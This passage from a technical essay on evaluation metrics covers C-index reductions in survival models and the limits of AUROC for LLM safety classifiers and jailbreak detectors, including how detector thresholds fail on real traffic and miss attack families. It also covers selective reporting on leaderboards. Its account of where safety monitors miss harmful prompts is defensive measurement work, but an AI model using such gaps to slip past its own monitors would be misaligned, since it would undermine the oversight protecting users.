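Li and colleagues tested whether each feature's effect on the hazard stays constant over the conversation, as a Cox model assumes. The effect of drift between consecutive prompts did not stay constant (p = 0.032 and 0.021 in the two Cox models). The evidence against a constant effect was stronger for the terms that let the effect of drift differ between language models (p = 0.003).

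If these effects change enough, the true hazards of two conversations can cross. For example, one may be in more danger at turn two and the other at turn six. Gandy and Matcham's theorem implies that no fixed score can then rank the pair correctly throughout. A forest can learn such a pattern, but if its predictions are reduced to one number, learning the pattern may raise the C-index only slightly. Non-proportional hazards don't always cross, so the tests show only that the hazards may have crossed.

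Li and colleagues also suggest that AFT models did better because they don't need proportional hazards. This can't explain the success of the Weibull version, which had the best integrated Brier score. Its hazard is

h(t) = (k/λ) · (t/λ)^(k−1)

where k is the same for every conversation and λ depends on the features. The ratio of two conversations' hazards is (λ₂/λ₁)^k, which doesn't change over time. The Weibull model therefore assumes proportional hazards too. A more likely reason for the gap is that the Cox models used turn-by-turn features and the AFT models used summaries.

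### The held-out test and the second metric

The study has two safeguards. Li and colleagues set aside 20% of the conversations as a test set, chose the models' settings by cross-validation on the rest, and used the test set only once. They chose those settings mainly by the integrated Brier score, which they reported alongside the C-index. The Brier score uses the survival probabilities directly, so they don't have to be reduced to a risk score.

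Using the Brier score instead of the C-index also changes the ranking. The forest is last by the C-index, but its Brier score of 0.190 is close to the AFT models' scores and far better than the Cox models' 0.34. A reader who needed probabilities, for example to decide when to warn a user, would therefore prefer the forest to either Cox model.

Some of the Brier scores are hard to interpret. Ignoring any adjustment for censoring, a constant forecast of 50% would score 0.25, so the Cox models did worse than a forecast with no information. Since they ranked conversations well, their survival curves were probably too high or too low overall. The log-normal AFT models have a Brier score of 0.000 at turn eight, which is implausibly good when many conversations were still correct. This could happen if the calculation left out conversations censored at that turn, because a model could then score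 perfectly by predicting that every conversation would fail.

The small differences in the C-index deserve little weight. Li and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and the best Cox model scores only 0.001 below the AFT models with the same number of features. The size of the test set is also unclear. A fifth of the data should be more than 800 conversations, but the test-set results for a warning system cover only 140. Because all nine language models answered the same questions, a question could also appear in both the training and test data.

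Sierra and colleagues recommend the restricted mean, which would have a natural horizon of eight turns for this dataset. Applying it to every model's curves would show whether the forest really ranks conversations worse. The curves would still have to use only information available before the failure.

### Comparing the AI models themselves

Survival methods can also compare language models directly. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) records the step at which an AI agent first makes a "claim" that ends its episode, and censors agents that have made no claim after 20 steps. It draws a survival curve for each group of agents and gives the restricted mean number of steps before a claim, which is comparable across groups because they share the 20-step limit. Two groups can have the same mean even if one makes most of its claims very early and the other makes them steadily,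 but the curves show this difference.

*HealthAgentBench* (2026) uses the C-index to compare AI agents that build medical prediction models. In five tasks, each on a different cancer, an agent predicts a survival time for every patient in a held-out group. The benchmark compares the agents' results with those of a Cox model and a random survival forest that use the same patients, features and data split. It also reduces both reference models' predictions to a single time per patient, which avoids comparing one model's survival curve with another's risk score.

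Every submission had a higher C-index than both reference models, so all the agents would have passed all five tasks on that measure alone. But a pass also required a lower error in predicted survival times and a lower integrated Brier score than both references. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and Opus 5.5 passed all five tasks, Sonnet 5.5 passed four, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 passed three each. Each agent had only one attempt per task, so a difference of one or two passes could be luck. The common format may also have weakened the reference models, because a single predicted time leaves out the uncertainty in a full survival curve.

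## What AUROC leaves undecided about a safety classifier

An evaluator can use the same reduction and metric code for every classifier and still mislead a buyer or regulator by reporting only AUROC. AUROC is the true-positive rate averaged over every false-positive rate from 0 to 100%, but an operator uses only one of those rates. The part of the ROC curve below a 1% false-positive rate can add at most 0.01 to the AUROC. A classifier could therefore have an AUROC of 0.99 and catch nothing at any false-positive rate below 1%.

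### Two guards with the same AUROC

Suppose Guard M puts 80% of harmful prompts and 1% of benign prompts in its top group, while Guard N puts all the harmful prompts and 21% of the benign ones in its top group. Both guards order the prompts within each group at random.

Both guards have an AUROC of 0.895. For Guard N, 79% of benign prompts fall outside the top group and rank below every harmful prompt. The other 21% are equally likely to rank above or below a given harmful prompt, so the AUROC is 0.79 + 0.21/2. The table shows what the two guards would do with a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful.

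| | Guard M | Guard N |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught at a 1% false-positive rate | 800 | 48 |
| False alarms at that rate | 9,990 | 9,990 |
| False alarms needed to catch 800 | 9,990 | 168,000 |
| False alarms needed to catch 950 | 752,000 | 199,000 |

The ROC curves of Guard M and Guard N cross at a false-positive rate of 17.5%. An operator who can tolerate few false alarms should choose Guard M, and one who must catch nearly every harmful request should choose Guard N. Even Guard M raises about 12 false alarms for each harmful request it catches, because harmful requests are rare. AUROC would be the same if half of all requests were harmful.

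ROC curves often cross. *Measuring classifier performance* (Hand, 2009) cites a comparison of several classifiers on ten datasets, in which one classifier had the highest curve throughout on only one dataset. Researchers tend to compare classifiers of similar quality, which makes crossings more likely.

### Small gaps in AUROC, large gaps in detection

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* reports both AUROC and the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate for the same detectors. Its own detector is a probe fitted on 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts, separately for each of twelve small language models. With the simplest fitting method, the probe for one model had an AUROC of 0.961 and detected 53% of harmful prompts. The same kind of probe for another model had an AUROC of 0.989 and detected 87%, a difference of 34 percentage points in detection.

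The rival products also differ much more in detection than in AUROC. The probe's figures here are averages over the twelve models, and the probe was fitted with a more elaborate method.

| Detector | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.998 | 99.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.994 | 93.2% |
| The study's probe | 0.982 | 79.7% |
| Latent Guard | 0.959 | 57.6% |
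| ShieldGemma | 0.939 | 30.4% |

AUROC ranks the five classifiers correctly for this operating point, but it doesn't show how much they differ there. Llama Guard 3's AUROC is only 0.004 below WildGuard's, yet it misses about 17 times as many harmful prompts.

The study reports "effective AUROC", which is the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC. Like pysurvival's C-index, this gives a detector credit for ranking cases backwards, and the evaluator needs the test labels to know whether high or low scores indicate a positive case. Probes pointing in a random direction had effective AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.74. Taking the larger value doesn't explain the 0.34 difference, because labelled examples had already fixed the direction of the probes in that comparison.

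The paper doesn't state how it turned the public classifiers' outputs into scores, and a different reduction might change those classifiers' results. The results also depend on the benign prompts, a third of which came from XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful. Depending on the source of the harmful prompts, ShieldGemma caught 80% to 95% of them when the benign prompts were ordinary instructions, but only 15% to 31% when the benign prompts came from XSTest. A buyer whose users seldom send prompts like those in XSTest could expect better results than 30.4%.

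### Thresholds that don't carry over

Reporting a detection rate at 1% or 5% false positives assumes the operator can set a threshold that achieves that false-positive rate. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested this assumption for detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safety training. They compared four detectors that use a language model's internal signals, plus a simple baseline that measures how unusual the text is. They ran each one on four chat models (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna) against twelve families of jailbreak.

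One evaluation set each threshold so that 5% of 200 curated benign prompts would exceed it, then measured false alarms on prompts from real users. For MTK, a detector that compares each prompt with stored benign and malicious examples, the false-positive rate was 11.6% on Llama-3, 23.6% on Llama-2, 25.2% on Vicuna and 27.2% on Mistral. At 27.2%, a million benign requests would produce 272,000 false alarms, compared with 50,000 at the intended 5%.

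A sample of 200 prompts is small, but Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that chance alone would rarely push the false-alarm rate above about 9%. Thresholds based on equally small samples of real-user prompts also produced fewer false alarms. One reason for the difference is that some of MTK's stored benign examples came from the same collection as the curated prompts. The curated prompts therefore got unusually low scores, which made the threshold too low for other users' prompts.

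Setting the threshold on real-user prompts lowered MTK's false-positive rate to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but its average detection rate over the twelve families fell from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama-2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama-3. Moving the threshold doesn't change AUROC, so a buyer couldn't have learned from AUROC that the higher detection rates came with so many false alarms.

The choice of operating point can also change which detector performs better. On Llama-3, MTK outperforms a linear probe on AUROC and at a 5% false positive rate, but does much worse at 1%.

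| Detector on Llama-3 | AUROC | Detection at 5% | Detection at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% |

The probe's lead in detection at 1% doesn't come from extra false alarms. Its actual false-positive rate was 0.4% (two of 500 benign prompts), against 0.6% (three of 500) for MTK. Rates based on so few false alarms are imprecise, but the gap in detection is large.

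Results for a single family of attacks can be even more sensitive. On Llama-2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 for one family. It caught 11% of those attacks at a false-positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%, because their scores were bunched just below the stricter threshold. On Mistral, detection of the same family could range from 0% to 100% depending on which stored examples were drawn, while AUROC over all the families stayed fairly stable.

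These detection rates count attack prompts, including ones that would have failed. A missed prompt therefore doesn't always lead to a harmful answer, so the rates can't be converted directly into an amount of harm prevented.

### Ranking dangerous scenes without labelling them

General-purpose models used as safety judges have a built-in threshold because they give whichever answer, "safe" or "unsafe", is more probable. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) examined 14 open models that accept images. In one example, a user's request for camera settings to photograph moving trains was paired with each of two photographs, one showing a rail yard from above and the other taken on the track. Qwen3.5-2B gave "unsafe" a probability of 8.5% for the first and 26.9% for the second. It ranked the scenes correctly but labelled both safe.

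On 600 such pairs from a benchmark called MSSBench chat, the same model ranked the unsafe scene higher 88.0% of the time, but only 69.8% of its labels were correct. Some gap is normal, because choosing the riskier of two scenes is easier than judging one alone. If safe and unsafe scores follow bell curves of equal width, the expected gap is

g = AUROC − Φ( Φ⁻¹(AUROC) / √2 )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Qwen3.5-2B's AUROC was 0.859, which gives 8.2 percentage points, but the actual gap was 18.2. The best single threshold would have removed about nine points of it.

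Ten of the 14 models had a gap clearly larger than expected from their AUROC. On the four other benchmarks with paired cases, this was true of 4, 6, 13 and 13 models. The order of the models can also change. Molmo2-O-7B had a lower AUROC (0.838) than Qwen3.5-2B but labelled more scenes correctly (74.9%).

A model's operator could try to correct the threshold without labelled data, for example by using the average score in a batch. On MSSBench chat, this recovered a median of 66% of the possible improvement when half the scenes were unsafe, but only 31% when a tenth were. Real traffic would probably contain an even smaller share of unsafe scenes.

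Users of an assistant see its answers, not its scores. When Barrios and Barrios gave 150 of the pairs to Qwen3.5-2B without any safety instruction, it warned of a risk in 55% of unsafe scenes and 45% of safe ones. Its scores had ordered 92% of those pairs correctly. The scores and warnings came from different prompts, so the results aren't directly comparable, but a high AUROC didn't guarantee useful warnings.

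The benchmark has a flaw that could have inflated the rankings. Its unsafe images tend to be larger than its safe ones, and a rule based only on an image's longest side labels 82.3% of all the scenes correctly. To check this, the researchers put every image on a canvas of the same size, and the AUROC of the two best models fell by only 0.013 and 0.006. The size of the threshold error is less certain, because rewording the prompt moved Qwen3.5-2B's error from 1.5 to 10.3 points and all 14 models had under 10 billion parameters.

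### Hand's objection

Hand's objection is more fundamental than the problem of crossing curves. When AUROC is used to measure how serious a classifier's mistakes are, it weights the same kinds of mistakes differently for different classifiers.

Suppose a guard's scores are accurate probabilities of harm. The cheapest threshold then depends only on the relative cost of the two errors:

c = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

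If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the operator should flag every prompt with a probability above 0.1. An evaluator who doesn't know the costs can average the loss over many values of c, giving more weight to the likelier ones. With π as the share of harmful prompts, the loss at threshold c is

L(c) = (1 − c) · π · (1 − TPR) + c · (1 − π) · FPR

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. Now let the weights be the distribution of the guard's own scores. Among prompts with score c, a share c is harmful and a share 1 − c is benign. Multiplying the weights by 1 − c therefore leaves only benign prompts, and the first term becomes π(1 − π) times the chance that a random harmful prompt scores below a random benign one. The second term comes to the same amount, so the average loss is

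2π(1 − π)(1 − AUROC)

Ranking guards by AUROC is thus the same as ranking them by average loss, where each guard's own scores determine which error penalties get the most weight. Guards M and N show how different these weights can be. In the table's example, half the prompts are harmful, and each guard gives every prompt in a group the group's true probability of harm.

| Guard | Weight | Relative cost |
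|---|---|---|
| M | 40.5% | A false alarm costs 80 times as much as a miss |
| M | 59.5% | A miss costs 5 times as much as a false alarm |
| N | 60.5% | A false alarm costs 5 times as much as a miss |
| N | 39.5% | A false alarm costs nothing |

The average loss is 0.0525 for both guards, but the two averages cover different costs. The harm done by a false alarm depends on the service and its users, so it shouldn't change with the guard. Hand likens comparing such averages to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres, then comparing the numbers.

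The proposed replacement, the H measure, uses the same weights for every classifier. By default, these follow a Beta(2,2) distribution, which is symmetrical and gives the most weight to cases where the two kinds of error are about equally serious. Using H instead of AUROC reverses the ranking of two models of bank customers in the 2009 paper. One has the higher AUROC, 0.591 against 0.567, but the lower H, 0.035 against 0.038.

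Hand concedes that the default is arbitrary, and *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) proposes a different one. Even a common set of weights may not give a useful answer. On a benchmark where half the examples are harmful, the original H is 0.68 for both Guard M and Guard N, so it separates them no better than AUROC does.

### The reply, and what survives

In *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011) accept the algebra behind the objection. They point out that the objection does not apply when AUROC is read as the probability of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one, because that probability means the same thing for every classifier. They also reject the assumption that operators always find the threshold that minimizes expected loss.

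In their alternative, every value of c is equally likely, and the operator sets the threshold at the score of a randomly chosen case, whatever the costs. On a scale where equal costs give the ordinary error rate, the expected loss is

2π(1 − π)(1 − AUROC) + (π² + (1 − π)²)/2

This average loss falls steadily as AUROC rises, and the assumed costs no longer depend on the classifier, so AUROC can be a coherent measure of average loss. Flach and colleagues add that H is closely related to an older measure, the area under the cost curve, and that its Beta(2,2) weights are no less arbitrary than uniform ones.

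The reply rebuts the charge that AUROC is incoherent, but it describes an operator who sets thresholds in a way nobody would choose for a safety classifier. On a benchmark that is half harmful, the expected loss is 0.30 for both Guard M and Guard N, and even a perfect ranking has a loss of 0.25 because the thresholds are poor. Hand's objection therefore still applies to anyone who treats AUROC as the average loss from using a classifier with well-chosen thresholds. The objection doesn't make an AUROC table a case of C-hacking, because AUROC counts every classifier's pairs by the same rule.

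Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012), in a paper on when AUROC is a suitable way to judge classifiers, describe a case closer to safety work in which the measure is coherent. A team of reviewers may have time to check only a fixed share of requests, however probable the harm, so the threshold has to differ between classifiers. But AUROC treats every share from 0 to 100% as equally likely, an assumption they call "seldom if ever appropriate". If the team can check at most 1% of requests, only 1% of the weight falls on shares it could use.

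Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) recommend choosing thresholds by a method that suits what is known about deployment, then comparing expected losses. An operator who must keep the false positive rate at or below 1% can compare detection rates at that limit, where Guard M catches 80% of harmful prompts and Guard N about 5%.

### When AUROC is the better choice

Developers often have to choose between probes before any customer has decided how many false alarms to accept, and different customers may decide differently. AUROC needs no threshold and no estimate of how bad each kind of error is, and two researchers with the same scores will get the same number. If one classifier's ROC curve is above another's throughout, that classifier is better at every operating point and has the higher AUROC.

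AUROC is easier to estimate than the detection rate at a low false positive rate. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, one probe had an AUROC of 0.981 (95% confidence interval 0.975 to 0.986) and a detection rate of 72% at 1% false positives (interval 46% to 84%). The test set had 750 benign prompts, so the seven or eight highest-scoring ones determined the threshold. With intervals this wide, differences between detectors in detection rate at 1% false positives could be mostly noise.

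AUROC helps explain a low detection rate. On Llama-3, the detectors MTK and HiddenDetect both caught almost none of one attack family at a 5% false positive rate. MTK's AUROC for that family was 0.918, so on average only about 8% of benign prompts scored above an attack prompt, and a somewhat lower threshold could catch many of these attacks. HiddenDetect's AUROC was 0.090, so about 91% of benign prompts scored higher than an attack prompt, and no reasonable threshold would help.

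Tehabsim and colleagues recommend keeping AUROC as a secondary metric, alongside the detection rate for each attack family at a strict false-positive limit and the false-positive rate reached on realistic traffic. A vendor could also publish the whole ROC curve, so that each buyer can look up its preferred operating point. The buyer would still need to check the threshold on its own benign requests. With 750 requests, the standard error of a 1% false-positive rate is about 0.36 percentage points, and with 10,000 it is about 0.1. Most services could collect 10,000 quickly, though someone would have to check that the requests were benign.

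## How much selective reporting can gain, and how to prevent it

An author who calculates several versions of a metric and reports only the highest score gains an advantage even when all the versions are equally good. A test set is finite, so each score is a little too high or too low by chance, and the highest is usually one that is too high.

Suppose the author tries m versions, the errors are normal with standard deviation σ, and any two errors have correlation ρ. On average, the best score then overstates performance by

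gain = σ · √(1 − ρ) · e_m

where e_m is the expected maximum of m independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. The square root appears because correlated errors have a common part, which raises or lowers all the versions together. Choosing between versions can exploit only the rest, which has a standard deviation of σ√(1 − ρ).

The table uses σ = 0.02, roughly the standard error of an AUROC of 0.85 measured on 200 harmful and 200 benign prompts.

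| Versions tried | Average gain, independent errors | Average gain, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 0.023 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.031 | 0.014 |
| 50 | 0.045 | 0.020 |

Different reductions of one model's output are tested on the same cases, so their errors are probably strongly correlated and the last column is the better guide. The correlation of 0.8 is only an illustration, and an author can estimate the real one by resampling the test cases many times and recalculating the metric for every reduction. Even a gain of 0.010 can decide a comparison, since the top four models on the METABRIC breast cancer data scored within 0.007 of one another with the restricted mean.

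Selective reporting can favour a new model even when both models are evaluated in the same way. Suppose two models are equally good, and an author applies each version of the evaluation to both, then reports the version that most favours the new model. A single version would put the new model ahead half the time. With five versions, at least one puts it ahead 97% of the time if the errors in the measured difference between the models are independent across versions, and 71% of the time if their correlation is 0.8.

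More test data reduces these gains, because four times as many cases halve σ, but it doesn't remove real differences between reductions. On METABRIC, DeepHit's scores with the restricted mean and by Antolini's index differ by 0.069, nearly seven times the average gain from picking the luckiest of five correlated versions. This gap would probably persist in a much larger sample because the two scores measure different things. On a fresh test set, a gain from luck would tend to disappear, but picking Antolini's index to favour DeepHit would probably work again.

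### Do researchers select their results?

*Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models* (White, Parsons and colleagues, 2023) examined 306,888 AUC values, including C-indices, from the abstracts of medical papers for signs of selection. Many authors call an AUC "good" or "excellent" once it passes 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, although these thresholds have no scientific basis. If nobody aimed for them, the published values should form a smooth distribution, but White and colleagues found clear excesses just above all three thresholds and shortfalls below them, amounting to thousands of values.

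This pattern is hard to explain without selection, but the histogram doesn't show who selected the results or why. Journals might have rejected papers with lower values. However, the pattern was similar in *PLOS ONE*, which doesn't select papers for impact or novelty. This suggests that authors are at least partly responsible. Some may have put their best result in the abstract and the rest in the body of the paper. Others may have tried several types of model, or several random seeds, believing that this was standard practice. White and colleagues accept that some of what they call hacking is unintentional.

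The method also misses most of the selection that matters for AI classifiers. AI researchers usually want to beat a rival's score, which could be any number. A researcher who raises an AUC from 0.74 to 0.77 crosses no threshold and leaves no visible bump.

AI leaderboards provide more direct evidence. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by users' votes between two anonymous answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the Arena let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and withhold scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. In a simulation, publishing only the best of ten versions raised a score by about 100 points, and a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of votes. Some of these researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The private versions were different models,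 so the best-scoring one may have been better, and the formula above covers only the part of the gain that comes from luck.

Researchers without a product to promote also have many choices. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed a comparison of 13 survival methods on 18 datasets. It considered eight subsets of the datasets, two metrics (Uno's C-index and the integrated Brier score) and four ways of filling in results when a method failed to run. These options make 64 versions of the study, even before anyone chooses how to combine results across datasets. The ranking of the methods depended on such choices. Nießl and colleagues think very few researchers intend to cheat, but readers cannot check whether researchers made their choices before or after seeing the results.

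### Metrics that don't match the aim

A metric can also mislead when an author uses it out of habit. Lillelund and colleagues reviewed 92 survival analysis papers from 2023 to 2025 and presented the results at ICML. About 72% of the papers used metrics that didn't match their stated aim, or didn't properly state, justify or correct for their assumptions about censoring. One paper aimed to predict when a patient would receive a particular diagnosis, but never measured the error in the predicted times. The 72% includes papers that partly met the criteria, so it isn't the share with wrong conclusions.

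Lillelund and colleagues propose five requirements for a metric:

- It should be proper.
- People should be able to understand it, ideally in units such as days or probabilities.
- It should depend only on a model's predictions, and not on the model's internal workings.
- It should get worse when probabilities are miscalibrated.
- It should remain valid under the kind of censoring in the data.

None of the seven rated metrics fully meets all five criteria. Harrell's, Uno's and Antolini's indices fail on properness and miscalibration. The integrated Brier score passes on both but handles censoring only partly.

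They also respond to two opposing views. One is that the C-index is a reasonable all-purpose metric for papers about new methods, because a better C-index often comes with better results on other metrics. They reply that good ranking doesn't guarantee accurate probabilities or times, and that models trained only to rank have done poorly on both. DeepHit's poor Brier scores support this reply, although its training also includes a likelihood term.

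Lillelund and colleagues argue that censoring may not bias all the models on a dataset equally, because the models can make different assumptions about censoring. They are answering the view that familiar metrics keep results comparable with earlier work and that any bias from censoring affects all the models alike. They add that the lack of a better metric doesn't justify a strong claim based on a bad one. The bias from censoring can differ even between models that make the same assumptions about it. In the five-person example with Ann, Bob and Cara, censoring removed particular pairs from the C-index, and two models may have made their mistakes on different pairs.

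### A reanalysis of three published models

*The C-index illusion*, from July 2026, tested these concerns on published models that predict hard-drive failures, defaults on loans between individuals, and users leaving online communities. It fixed five hypotheses in advance, including that the C-index and the integrated Brier score would rank the models differently.

The study didn't establish this. The two metrics ranked the models identically for hard drives and online communities. They disagreed for loans, but comparing only two models wasn't enough to tell a real reversal from chance.

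| Loan model | C-index, original paper | C-index, reanalysis | Integrated Brier score, reanalysis (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Cox | 0.659 | 0.656 | 0.547 |
| Boosted Cox | 0.674 | 0.650 | 0.481 |

The evidence for the apparent reversal is even weaker than the test suggests. In the original paper, the boosted model had the higher C-index, which agrees with its better Brier score. It had the lower C-index in the reanalysis, probably because the original paper didn't fully specify its settings. Both Brier scores are also much worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would get without censoring weights, so something may be wrong with the predicted probabilities or the weights. The hard-drive comparison also had only two models, so its agreement is weak evidence in the other direction.

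The evidence on calibration is stronger. The hard-drive model had a C-index of 0.96 but failed a calibration test, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹³⁶. With almost 18,000 drives, even small errors would produce a tiny p-value, so the size of the errors is more informative. The model predicted that 12.4% of drives would fail within three years, and 14.6% did. This check used the same drives as the model fitting, and the test assumes that censoring is unrelated to the risk of failure.

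### What each safeguard prevents

Fixing the reduction before anyone sees the test results prevents an author from picking whichever version scores best. The plan has to cover everything that could change the score, including any date or horizon, the treatment of ties, the software version and the rule for excluding cases. It is easy to leave a gap. For example, *The C-index illusion* planned to accept a hypothesis about bias in estimated default rates if the bias was large enough in at least three of five credit ratings. The data had seven ratings, and three met the threshold. The hypothesis passes if three ratings are enough, but fails if the rule means 60% of ratings. Because the plan was public, the authors had to explain the ambiguity and report both readings.

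A developer who has learned from earlier experiments that a model does better on one index than on others can choose that index in advance, and readers can't tell this from the plan. White and colleagues add that few researchers have adopted registered reports, which commit them to a plan before the results are in, and that protocols don't completely prevent later changes.

Choosing the reduction on separate data removes the expected gain from luck. A developer can try five reductions on validation data, keep the best and score it once on the test data, where the luck that helped it win doesn't carry over. This is a good way to find the reduction that best predicts a fixed label, though the event's probability is the natural choice when the label defines an event. The method doesn't work well for choosing the metric, because DeepHit would probably score best on Antolini's index every time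 on validation data and keep that advantage on the test data.

An author could also try several splits into training and test data and report the best result, so Sierra and colleagues recommend cross-validation or repeated resampling rather than a single split.

Reporting every version prevents authors from hiding the unfavourable ones. Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish all scores permanently and to limit private testing, for example to three versions per company at a time. Readers who know how many versions an author tried can use the gain formula to judge whether luck could explain a lead. But a long list can make a bad result easy to miss, and about 1% of medical abstracts that gave any AUC values gave 20 or more. The list is easier to interpret if authors name one main version in advance and put the others in a table.

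Sharing the code and each case's outputs is the best protection against mismatched reductions, because anyone can then recalculate the scores. The files need to contain the full outputs, such as every category probability or token score, because nobody can check another reduction from the final scores alone.

Shared code also exposes differences between software packages. In simulations with censoring that depended on the event time, *The C-index illusion* found that one package overstated Uno's index by 0.135 and another overstated it by 0.066. A written description of the data may not be enough to reproduce a result either. The study first got a C-index of 0.981 for the hard-drive model, and matched the published 0.958 only after working out which drives the original researchers had included.

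*A Reproducible and Extensible Framework for Benchmarking Competing Risks Survival Models* (Sierra, McLean and colleagues, 2026) shows how to organise such a comparison. The framework handles data in which one event, such as death from cancer, rules out another, such as death from heart disease. It saves the data splits in a format that both R and Python can read, trains six kinds of model on them, and evaluates all the predicted curves with the same code, which measures calibration, ranking, prediction error and usefulness for clinical decisions. A developer can add a new model without rewriting the evaluation.

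Sharing files can't reveal experiments that the author left out of them. For a safety classifier, publishing each prompt's score on a public benchmark would also show attackers which harmful prompts the classifier misses. A developer could instead give the full files to an independent auditor and publish only the code and summary results.

### What proper scores add

For a yes-or-no outcome, the Brier score and the log score (the average logarithm of the probability given to what happened) are both proper and need no reduction. A calibration check also shows the direction of the errors, such as whether a guard's risk estimates are too high.

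Evaluators still need to choose between the Brier score and the log score in advance. If a guard gives a harmful prompt a 0.1 probability of being harmful, the penalty is 0.81 under the Brier score and 2.3 under the log score. If it gives 0.001, the Brier penalty rises only to about 1, but the log penalty rises to 6.9. A guard with a few extremely confident mistakes could therefore beat another guard on the Brier score and lose to it on the log score.

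Proper scores also can't make a comparison fair when one provider reveals only labels. In the earlier example, Guard X ranked eight prompts better than Guard Y did.

| Output used for the Brier score | Guard X | Guard Y |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Labels, treated as probabilities of 1 and 0 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

Guard X has the lower (better) score in both rows, but as with AUROC, Guard Y appears better if only Y's provider reveals probabilities. The log score would distort the comparison even more, because a single wrong label gives the true outcome a probability of zero and makes the penalty infinite.

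An evaluator could use separate labelled data to find what share of flagged prompts are harmful, and assign that share as the probability for every flagged prompt. The same method works for unflagged prompts, and a similar one works for a rival that outputs only ranks. The resulting score is fair for the labels or ranks combined with the assigned probabilities, but it doesn't evaluate the rival's own probabilities. The other guards should have the same data for recalibration.

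*From Classification Accuracy to Proper Scoring Rules* (Resin, 2023) develops metrics for classifiers with many possible classes. These metrics use one scale to compare a single named class, a list of the most likely classes with their probabilities, and a full distribution. Resin finds the Brier score particularly suitable for this. However, such metrics can't recover probabilities that a provider has withheld.

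### Using the size of score differences

The C-index ignores how far apart two risk scores are. Hartman and Richards (2026), in *Smooth Concordance Metrics for Survival Models*, argue that pairs of people with almost the same risk can therefore dominate it, even though doctors care more about large differences. They model the probability that person i has the event before person j as

P(Tᵢ < Tⱼ | Rᵢ − Rⱼ) = exp( ν(Rᵢ − Rⱼ) ) / ( 1 + exp( ν(Rᵢ − Rⱼ) ) )

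where R is the risk score. They estimate ν from the comparable pairs, with weights for censoring. When the score difference grows by one unit, the odds that person i has the event first are multiplied by exp(ν), which is the odds ratio. A higher value means that large score differences are more informative.

Hartman and Richards tried this on breast cancer recurrence data. Adding hormone-receptor levels and the number of affected lymph nodes to a simple model raised the C-index from 0.53 to 0.64 and the odds ratio for one standard deviation of score difference from 1.11 to 1.88. With an odds ratio of 1.88, the higher-risk patient in a pair relapses first 65% of the time if the scores are one standard deviation apart, and 87% of the time if they are three apart. The C-index leaves out this useful detail. But Hartman and Richards describe the C-index of 0.64 as low and the odds ratio of 1.88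 as very meaningful, although both come from the same predictions, so choosing which one to report is another way to make a model sound better.

When a metric uses the size of the scores, a developer can also improve the result by rescaling them. If a developer halves every risk score, the differences between scores halve, ν doubles and the odds ratio per unit is squared. An odds ratio of 1.88 would become 3.53 with no change in the ranking. Measuring differences in standard deviations, as in the breast cancer example, cancels out such a change of units.

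It doesn't cancel out uneven stretching. Suppose patients are split equally into low-, middle- and high-risk groups. A middle-risk patient has the event before a low-risk one 52% of the time. A high-risk patient has it before a middle-risk one 80% of the time and before a low-risk one 82% of the time. The metrics below use only pairs of patients from different groups.

| Scores for low, middle and high risk | C-index | Odds ratio per standard deviation |
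|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 0.71 | 2.76 |
| 0, 1, 10 | 0.71 | 3.27 |

The higher odds ratio from stretching the scores is partly justified, because the high-risk group is well separated from the others. But if a developer tried many ways of stretching the scores on the test data, some of the gain would be due to chance. The method also lets users replace the score difference in the formula with another increasing function of it. For a safety classifier, switching from probabilities to log-odds would leave AUROC unchanged but could change the smooth metric, so a classifier that outputs a single probability would lose some of its protection against selective reporting.

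Fixing the scale and the function in advance would limit selective reporting. Some scores also have a natural scale. For example, ν equals 1 if a Cox model is correct and R is its predicted log relative hazard. If ν is judged by how close it is to 1, developers have no reason to inflate it. Hartman and Richards note that their metric, unlike the C-index, depends on a model of how score differences relate to outcomes, and that other uses may require measures such as calibration.

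### A reporting statement for a misuse classifier

Sierra and colleagues conclude that it isn't enough to write "calculated the C-index" in a paper. The same applies to AUROC when a classifier has several outputs. Here is a statement for an invented misuse classifier, Guard K, and two invented rivals.

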